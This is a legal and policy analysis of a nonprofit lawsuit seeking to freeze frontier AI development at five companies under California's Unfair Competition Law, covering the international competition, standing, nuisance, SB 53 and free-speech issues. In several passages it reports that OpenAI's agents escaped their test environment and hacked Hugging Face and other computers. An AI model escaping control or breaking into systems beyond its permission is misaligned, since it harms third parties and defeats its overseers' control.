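Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales. They put its computing power at about 81,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

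China's main problem is a shortage of good chips, rather than of buildings or electricity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The gap in data centre capacity is smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

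A 14-fold gap in computing power seems too large for a lag of a few months. If algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, closing it would take about two and a half years. The lag is shorter partly because companies use much of their computing power for customers and experiments, so a training run need not be 14 times larger. Chinese developers have also borrowed a good deal from the United States.

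*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, describes three ways Chinese developers get American technology: using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and distilling American models. Moonshot accessed the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through foreign data centres and used them to train Kimi K3.

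All three sources are closing. The United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. Since 19 November, data centres in five countries have needed US licences to host advanced chips for Chinese users, though existing sites have a 90-day grace period. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more strictly since September, and Chinese researchers say that suspicious accounts now get weaker answers.

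In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated China's lag at three to six months and thought it could reach nine if distillation became impossible. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit.

### When outsiders would pass the frozen level

Suppose that outside developers can do what the frontier companies could do L months earlier, and that they keep their pace. If the frontier companies stop, the outside developers will catch up after L months and then pass them. Counting from 12 November 2026, they would catch up in February 2027 if the lag is three months, in May if it is six, and in August if it is nine.

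These dates are a problem for the lawsuit because it could take years and the baseline stays fixed. If the plaintiffs won a final judgment in late 2028 and the lag was six months, outsiders would have passed the baseline about 18 months earlier. The five companies would have to withdraw their newer models while anyone could download a model stronger than the baseline from Moonshot or Amazon.

By the same reasoning, a partial freeze would delay the frontier by L months, however long it lasts, if outsiders keep their pace. After two years, for example, the world's best model would come from outsiders and would be L months behind where the frontier would have been without the freeze.

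If other developers are L months behind the frozen level at their old pace and slow to a fraction p of that pace, they pass the frozen level after L/p months. Once they have passed it, the delay to the frontier T months after the freeze is L + (1 − p)T months.

| Outsiders' lag | Their pace during the freeze | They pass the frozen level after | Delay to the frontier after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
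| 3 months | Unchanged | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | Half | 18 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | A quarter faster | About 5 months | None |

How fast outsiders progress matters much more than how far behind they are. They would slow down if they depend on the frontier companies' models, but mostly after catching up. The November 2026 models would stay on sale, and developers that could still distil from them could reach the same level. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from. Outsiders would also lose the hints each new release gives about which methods work, and would have to pay for more failed experiments themselves.

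Other forces would speed up the developers not bound by the order. Researchers who had joined a frontier company to build the strongest models would have a reason to leave, and the frontier companies would have spare chips. Google could rent those chips to an outside developer without breaking the order, as long as that developer was really working for itself.

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models were already improving faster than closed ones. The length of task they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At that rate, open models would make up their 4.4-month lag in 3.1 months if closed models were frozen. But if both trends continued without a freeze, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, because developers of open models partly learn from closed ones.

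Progress at half the old pace seems plausible for Chinese developers, given their shortage of chips. It is much less plausible for Amazon and Microsoft, which have huge data centres, can buy Nvidia's best chips and could hire the frontier companies' staff within weeks. The fastest developer not bound by the injunction would set the world's frontier, so leaving out those two companies may weaken the freeze more than Chinese competition does. The plaintiffs could sue them as well, but both are based in Washington state, and a California court has less authority over them.

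### Whether a partial freeze would reduce the risk

The usual objection is that the United States would give up its lead to China. Vice President JD Vance raised it in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, asking whether China would pause if America did. President Trump favours rapid development for much the same reason, according to the Associated Press.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow down but shares part of this worry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that when many developers can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they do it, including how they test their models and whether they hold back a dangerous one. If that is right, stopping five companies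 could make the world's strongest models less safe, because someone with weaker safeguards might build them.

The five companies' record weakens this argument, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But the argument is stronger for open-weight models, whoever builds them, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. OpenAI could at least switch off its agents' model after the attack.

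Another objection is that chips would pile up during the freeze and allow a sudden jump when it ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) for building advanced AI sooner, when fewer spare chips exist. Suppose a freeze lasted two years, the companies doubled their chips each year, and algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found. With four times the chips and algorithms eight times as efficient, the first new training run would have 32 times the effective computing power of the last one before the freeze. A judge could prevent most of the jump by raising the ceiling in steps. The companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for stronger models.

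*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that society may need the option to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted tools to pace the whole frontier and warned that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, so their statement is not an endorsement of the lawsuit.

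A court order could relieve some of that pressure by stopping five rivals at once. The companies may not be able to coordinate a stop themselves without legal risk. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reports a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Companies are in a much better legal position if they slow down under a judge's order than if they agree to it among themselves.

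Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting Amodei, whose company is winning that race, set the pace.

Supporters can also point to DeepSeek's estimate as evidence that a freeze would slow followers. If its researchers expect to fall further behind when they can no longer learn from American models, they would presumably also make slower progress if those models stopped improving. But the estimate assumes that the frontier keeps advancing, so it does not show how long they would take to pass it if it stopped.

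It is harder to test the hope that an American freeze would lead to a wider agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, want a worldwide ban because they think the result would be the same whichever country built it. An American freeze might help by showing that the United States would accept limits itself, and inspections at five companies would give negotiators practical experience. But a judge in San Francisco cannot negotiate with China, so the freeze would also give away something that American negotiators could have traded for Chinese limits. They would have the most to offer before Chinese developers caught up, which could be as early as spring 2027.

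## The legal basis in California's Unfair Competition Law

To get the injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the four nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair, and that the order is necessary to prevent it. The companies will probably challenge all three points early with a demurrer, which asks a judge to dismiss a case even if every fact in the complaint is true. If the case proceeds, a judge will decide it without a jury, as the California Supreme Court confirmed for UCL cases in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020).

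### Whether the nonprofits lost money

Before 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf, and some lawyers made money by threatening small shops over trivial violations. Voters ended this with Proposition 64, and section 17204 now requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition." Justice Evans wrote in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, a 2023 decision of the state's Supreme Court, that an organisation cannot rely on its members' losses.

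The California Medical Association, which represents about 37,000 doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of disciplining doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting regulators, according to Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* Two lower courts held that this time did not count as a loss, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion.

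The Supreme Court disagreed, because an organisation pays for its employees' time and cannot use the same hours twice. Under the rule, as quoted by the appellate law firm GMSR, an organisation can sue if it spends money "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission" to respond to a practice that threatens that mission. The cost of preparing or bringing the lawsuit doesn't count. The loss can be small but not trivial, according to Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities to Create Organizational Standing*.

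The four nonprofits have clearly written their claim of diverted resources with this case in mind. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971, so its mission long predates the lawsuit. If its staff dropped other projects after the July attack to advise the public about AI agents, those hours probably count as diverted resources. The Alliance for Secure AI's mission fits the lawsuit better, but the companies will argue that it would have spent the same money on AI risk whatever they did. Heat Initiative would have to explain how recursive self-improvement relates to children's safety online. One qualified plaintiff is normally enough for a case like this to proceed.

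The plaintiffs will also need separate records for each company. Hours spent on the incidents described at the start of the complaint would not show that Google, Meta or SpaceX caused the nonprofits any loss.

Public Citizen also cannot have spent staff time in 2026 because of a model that nobody has built. The plaintiffs therefore have to treat the companies' current training and research as the unfair practice, even though the order they want concerns future models.

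The companies can also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose something. The *Aetna* decision drew on older and more generous federal cases, because Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law. The companies could ask the California Supreme Court to reconsider *Aetna*, but until it does, a San Francisco judge has to follow it. The nonprofits will probably get past a demurrer on standing, but standing will be harder to prove later, when they have to produce timesheets and budgets.

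### Unlawful and unfair practices

The UCL bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice," as quoted on the legal site JD Supra. The nonprofits rely on the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of this ban.

Under the UCL's unlawful branch, a plaintiff with standing can sue to stop a business practice that breaks almost any other federal, state or local law, often even when that law gives private plaintiffs no right to sue. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes an earlier case in which the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence through ChatGPT. Basing a UCL claim on a licensing law is ordinary, although the firm calls this claim unconventional.

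A practice can be unfair without breaking any law. California courts have never agreed on what "unfair" means outside disputes between competitors, and they use at least three tests.

Some courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The plaintiffs would cite the risk of catastrophe, and the companies would cite new medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper software. Anthropic would have difficulty calling the risk trivial. In the Platkin LLP complaint, the plaintiffs cite a warning in Anthropic's November share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a judge has no accepted method for estimating how likely such an incident is.

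Other courts require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy found in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. Computer crime laws contain a policy against hacking, but a Californian policy against making AI more capable is much harder to find.

A third group of courts borrows a test from federal consumer law. The injury must be substantial, it must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and consumers must have been unable to reasonably avoid it. Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided an attack that OpenAI had not noticed. It is less clear whether the test covers injuries to another business, or to people who never bought anything.

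A judge who disliked the suit could choose the second test and dismiss most of the unfairness claim. The plaintiffs are safer if they can show that the companies broke an existing law.

### The five practices

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, but press accounts do not match each one with a statute. Public nuisance is the most likely common basis, because the Associated Press describes the alleged wrong as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers, which closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The table lists the other laws that fit best.

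| Practice | Existing law it might break | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Public nuisance | No statute forbids it, and most of the feared harm lies in the future |
| Building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Public nuisance | The same, and experts disagree about which systems would qualify |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Public nuisance; SB 53, if a company ignores its own safety plan | A judge must estimate the risk |
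| Deploying systems that hack third parties | State and federal computer crime laws; public nuisance | The crimes require knowledge or intent |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | Public nuisance; SB 53 in some cases | An escape that harms nobody may break no law |

Hacking is the easiest of the five to call unlawful. Section 502 of California's Penal Code forbids knowingly accessing computers without permission, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is similar. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the company knew enough about what its agents were doing, or persuade a court to treat the agents' knowledge as the company's own.

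Another lawsuit may produce the evidence the nonprofits need. On 16 November, four days after they sued, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court under the same law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could decide a claim under section 502, because a company that missed them would not have known about the misuse.

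The listed practices also match the requested order poorly. Three of the five concern deployment, though the July attack took place during internal testing. If a judge found that the companies were deploying systems that hack people, the obvious remedy would be to stop them deploying those systems, but the requested order would leave them in use. A ban on building artificial general intelligence, which the plaintiffs describe as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, would not by itself justify stopping every model slightly better than today's. The only close match is between the practice of recursive self-improvement and the order's ban on autonomous AI research.

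### Public nuisance

Section 3479 of the Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything "injurious to health" or an "obstruction to the free use of property" that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, which again means weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. Maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so it fits the unlawful branch well.

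Section 3493 lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, "but not otherwise." The injury must differ in kind from what everyone else suffers, which is a problem for the nonprofits because the fear of losing control of AI is so widely shared. They will reply that they are suing under the UCL, which has its own standing rule and often lets plaintiffs enforce laws they could not enforce directly. The companies will say that "but not otherwise" is an outright bar, and that nobody can use the UCL to get around one. That argument is strong enough to put the nonprofits' whole nuisance claim at risk. Bonta does not face this problem, because section 3494 lets public officers sue to end a public nuisance.

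#### What the lead paint case adds

*People v. ConAgra* (2017) is the best California precedent for treating a product as a public nuisance. Santa Clara County and nine other cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier or had taken over businesses that did. After a 2013 trial, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. The appeals court upheld their liability only for homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for interiors after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

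To hold the paint companies liable, the governments had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing the hazard this would create. Proving that they had sold a dangerous product was not enough. The court inferred the companies' knowledge from what the industry had learned and discussed early in the twentieth century.

Proof of what the AI companies knew is much easier to find, because their executives have talked about the danger for years. The Platkin LLP complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and Google DeepMind's paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

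But *ConAgra* requires knowledge of the hazard that the promoted use would create. Lead paint in a child's bedroom is dangerous as soon as it starts to flake, and doctors had already seen children poisoned by it. Amodei's estimate concerns a range of possible futures, not a known defect in a particular product. Evidence that OpenAI knew its test environment leaked would meet the standard far better than an executive's estimate of catastrophic risk.

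California courts have also allowed nuisance claims over products other than paint. In January 2026 an appeals court declined to review a ruling that let a claim over plastic bottles go ahead, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*. The Chamber, which opposed the claim, says it rests merely on producing and selling a lawful product. The refusal is a weak precedent, because an appeals court can decline an early review without agreeing with the ruling. The plaintiffs in a federal suit over Exxon's plastics likewise combine a nuisance claim with a UCL claim (Northern District of California, 2025).

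#### Harm that has not happened yet

A nuisance can exist before anyone gets hurt. Nineteenth-century American courts treated gunpowder stored among houses as a nuisance because it might explode, and the fund in *ConAgra* paid to protect children whom the paint had not yet poisoned. In both examples, though, the danger was already physically present and people understood how it worked.

In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeals court held that fear of a future injury could not by itself support a private nuisance claim. The plaintiffs owned a business park next to fuel tanks near an airport, and they said an explosion would be devastating. The court also rejected their public nuisance claim because they had suffered no special injury, and the nonprofits face the same problem.

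A federal case, *Michigan v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), helps the plaintiffs more. Several Great Lakes states asked the courts to close shipping locks near Chicago because an invasive carp might otherwise reach Lake Michigan and ruin its fisheries. The appeals court accepted that a threatened nuisance could justify an injunction and that a "non-trivial chance" of invasion was a serious enough threat at that early stage of the case. The states still lost their motion, partly because government agencies were already working hard to keep the carp out. The decision does not bind a California court.

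The plaintiffs weigh future harm by multiplying its size by its probability. By that measure, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any benefit. In most nuisance cases, a judge instead asks first whether the harm is likely enough to take seriously, and only then how bad it would be. The *Michigan* court set a low threshold for likelihood, and the *Koll-Irvine* court set a high one.

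So the nuisance claim is strongest for harm that has already occurred and is likely to happen again, such as attacks by escaped agents. The plaintiffs need something like human extinction to explain why improvement itself must stop, but extinction does not fit that description, however seriously one takes the risk.

### Whether section 17203 covers research

Under section 17203 of the UCL, anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition may be enjoined". The court may make whatever orders are "necessary to prevent the use or employment" of an unfair practice.

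The words "proposes to engage" in section 17203 let a judge act before a company does anything wrong. The nonprofits must still show that the proposed conduct would itself be unfair competition, and lawful research does not qualify merely because it might lead to unfair competition. A judge can forbid a planned training run if training a stronger model is a public nuisance. If the wrong is hacking, the judge can forbid hacking and whatever makes it likely.

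Under that last category, a judge can forbid otherwise lawful acts when there is no other effective way to stop unlawful ones. The *Acuna* injunction, for example, forbade gang members to appear together in public, which is normally lawful. A judge who believed that nobody could make a stronger agent safe might forbid stronger agents for the same reason.

The companies would then argue that a freeze isn't "necessary", because a judge could instead order all five to train and test their models offline, as OpenAI now does, with monitoring and an outside inspector. The plaintiffs could reasonably reply that OpenAI's models found new routes to the internet. But OpenAI discovered those routes by looking for them, which suggests that tests and repairs can provide some of the protection a freeze would.

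The courts' handling of other dangerous products also suggests restraint. In *Consumers Union v. Alta-Dena Certified Dairy* (1992), a dairy had advertised raw milk as safe and healthy although it could carry deadly bacteria. The appeals court upheld a UCL order that required health warnings but let the dairy keep selling the milk.

In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff with standing can seek an injunction whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future harm, so the nonprofits do not need to bring a class action. Their difficulty is linking the freeze to a proven wrong. Hetzscholdt likewise distinguishes showing that AI poses serious risks from showing that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology.

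### SB 53 and the safe harbour

The companies will argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier AI and chose not to stop it. They will rely mainly on *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which a mobile phone seller sued a network operator for selling phones below cost to attract subscribers. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to challenge conduct that lawmakers have permitted, a rule that lawyers call the safe harbour.

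The court held that the safe harbour applies only when another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. A law that merely fails to forbid something does not permit it. For example, the court said, the statute defining robbery doesn't make murder lawful. For nuisance claims, section 3482 of the Civil Code similarly protects only what a person does "under the express authority of a statute".

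SB 53 gives nobody the authority to approve a model, so no company can say that California licensed its next one. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also assess the dangers of using their models internally, including the danger that a model evades oversight. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

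SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the legislature took seriously the same dangers they do. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. If a company ignored its published plan, the plaintiffs could try to borrow that violation under the UCL, although only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million.

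The companies have a better argument based on what happened before SB 53. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. The companies can fairly say that the state considered and rejected a stricter law, and that the nonprofits want a judge to impose something even stricter.

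That history probably doesn't create a safe harbour, because vetoing a bill doesn't authorize what the bill would have banned. SB 1047 would also have let companies train a dangerous model and banned only its use or release, so it didn't propose a freeze. But the history would matter to a judge deciding whether a court should rule on this question at all.

### Whether a judge would leave the question to lawmakers

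A judge can abstain from, or refuse to hear, a UCL claim that would require the court to make complex economic policy or to supervise an order that an agency could handle better. Abstention applies to remedies within a judge's discretion, such as injunctions, and the nonprofits are asking only for remedies of this kind.

In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health insurer, PacifiCare, had paid an intermediary a fixed amount per patient and left it to bear the risk of higher costs. The intermediary collapsed, a hospital went unpaid, and the hospital's owner called the arrangement unfair. The appeals court refused to decide whether it was, because it would have had to work out how insurers, doctors and hospitals ought to share the cost of care. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another court declined to order nursing homes to employ enough nurses, because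 that would have required classifying each home and counting its staff's hours, which was already the state health department's job.

An injunction against five AI companies would be far harder to administer than either of those. The judge would have to choose tests of capability, appoint an overseer and rule on new training methods for years. The choice between faster medical research and a lower risk of disaster is also clearly a policy question. When a lawyer in Hawaii sued OpenAI over the safety of its products, the company made a related argument, that the "political question doctrine" barred the case, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Under that doctrine, courts leave certain questions to the elected branches. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* reports that the federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing but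 let the plaintiff rewrite the nuisance claim.

The nonprofits can reply that abstention makes sense only if someone else is better placed to decide. California has a department that licenses nursing homes but none that licenses AI models. The companies may answer that Congress will act soon, since Democrats won it back in November and, the Associated Press reports, want to regulate the industry. But a judge does not have to wait for a law that Congress hasn't passed, and President Trump could veto one.

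Judges also can't abstain just because a case is difficult. In *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), the appeals court that covers San Francisco let nursing home residents sue over staffing, despite *Alvarado*. The legislature had set a minimum number of nursing hours, so the trial court only had to apply it. The decision is encouraging for a claim based on the computer crime laws, which already define what is illegal. It does little for the general freeze, because no legislature has limited how capable an AI model may be.

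A judge could also abstain from only part of the case, declining to set a ceiling on capability but still forbidding the companies to test hacking agents on systems that can reach the internet. Such an order would address the wrong Bonta alleges in the state's own suit, which is how OpenAI tested its models, not that they were improving.

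## First Amendment and federal-law objections

The companies could also resist the requested order on federal grounds, because the US Constitution and acts of Congress override conflicting California law. They have not yet raised these grounds, because none appears to have responded to the complaint. Some of the same companies have relied on free speech, federal pre-emption and a move to federal court in other cases, so those objections are easy to foresee. An objection about interstate commerce is more speculative.

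### Whether building a model is speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging free speech. It applies here even though private groups are suing, because a court order is government action.

A language model writes text for people to read, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the US Supreme Court treated creating and distributing information as speech. The First Amendment also protects some of the steps before publication. The Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), and a federal appeals court protected the act of tattooing along with the tattoo in *Anderson v. Hermosa Beach* (2010). The companies could argue that training a model deserves similar protection because it is a necessary step in producing the model's answers.

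They would also cite two cases about encryption software, which 1990s export rules treated much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held 2–1 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which a law professor in Ohio brought over similar code, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that what a program can do is relevant to how far the government may regulate it.

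*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) binds a San Francisco judge, unlike the previous two decisions. Andrew Bunner had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The California Supreme Court accepted that the code was speech but held that a judge could forbid Bunner to post it, because the order protected trade secrets and did not target an idea. An appeals court later threw out the order because the program had spread too widely to be a secret.

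A model's parameters are further from speech than any of this code. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The free-speech claim is much stronger for scientific papers. The freeze probably doesn't cover research on algorithms, in which case the companies' researchers could keep publishing their ideas.

### Rulings on what chatbots write

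No appeals court appears to have settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model would qualify. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

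In the same week as the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional limits on suits by public figures, and did not decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. That question is still open in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

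Even if the output is speech, the freeze would not suppress any opinion or subject, because the November 2026 models would stay on sale and could still discuss everything they do now. Judges are more lenient with restrictions that do not depend on what is said. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court upheld the law because Congress wanted to protect users' data from China. But it deferred to Congress on national security, and no legislature has made a similar finding in favour of a freeze.

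An injunction also faces a stricter test than a statute. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. Preventing cyberattacks is a significant interest, but the freeze is hard to justify as necessary because it would block improvements in tutoring as well as hacking, and an order to train and test offline would burden almost no speech. The ban on autonomous AI research is easier to defend than the general freeze, because agents running experiments inside a laboratory are not speaking to the public.

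The companies would need evidence of what speech the order would stop. xAI, now part of SpaceX, lost for lack of such evidence in March 2026, when it tried to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge faulted its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on free speech, according to an excerpt from the ruling on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

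The companies could also object on free-speech grounds that the plaintiffs want to punish them for speaking frankly about risk, since the complaint is full of their executives' warnings. AI companies do have free-speech rights. After the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding that the government had probably retaliated against its speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Free-speech groups and the libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

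The nonprofits, however, use the warnings only as evidence of what the companies knew. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of use in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), where prosecutors relied on a defendant's words to prove a motive.

### Why courts distrust orders in advance

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens. The law professor Alexander Bickel said that the threat of later punishment chills speech, while a prior restraint freezes it. A judge who issues one must predict what harm the words would do, whereas in a trial held afterwards everyone can examine the words themselves. The order also stops speech that might turn out to be lawful.

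In many American courts, a person who disobeys an injunction can be punished even if the order was unconstitutional. In California, however, under *People v. Gonzalez* (1996), a person can disobey an order and challenge its validity at the contempt hearing. A company could therefore train a forbidden model and raise a First Amendment defense afterwards, though its executives would risk jail if the court rejected it.

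The leading case on prior restraint, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), also involved a public nuisance. A Minnesota judge had used a state law that treated scandalous newspapers as nuisances to shut down one that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed the order. The nonprofits would answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York closed a bookshop as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the state objected to the prostitution, not the books.

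An order against agents that break into computers resembles the one in *Arcara*, because hacking is conduct. An order based on the plaintiffs' fear that chatbots will help people build biological weapons is closer to the one in *Near*, because the harm would come from what the model tells its users. The nonprofits would therefore do better to defend the freeze as a way to prevent hacking.

They would also have a stronger case after a trial than when seeking a preliminary injunction, which comes before anything has been proved at trial. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid a woman to repeat statements once they had been proved defamatory at trial.

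#### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive*, a court came closer than any other has to accepting the plaintiffs' reasoning about catastrophe. In early 1979, the government learned that *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which authorises injunctions against revealing certain nuclear data.

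Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He concluded that wrongly silencing a magazine would be a less serious mistake than helping to cause a nuclear war, which would end everyone's right to speak.

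On 16 September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

The nonprofits can use the decision to argue that a small chance of an immense disaster justifies an early order. But Warren acted at the government's request, under a statute Congress had written for this purpose, and his order covered only the secret technical parts of one article. The injunction also became pointless once an outsider published the information. A freeze on five companies would similarly lose much of its value once other developers passed the frozen level.

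The companies could raise a free-speech defense within weeks under section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the anti-SLAPP law. It lets a defendant ask a judge to strike claims that arise from protected speech, and the motion normally halts the exchange of evidence. Section 425.17 exempts suits brought only in the public interest from such motions. The nonprofits' suit probably qualifies, because they seek no benefit for themselves that the public would not share.

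### Federal policy on AI and state law

Pre-emption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The companies' main problem is that, as of early December 2026, no act of Congress appears to regulate the building of frontier models or to stop states from doing so.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. The task force could support the companies in this case, but an executive order cannot override state law unless Congress has given the president that power.

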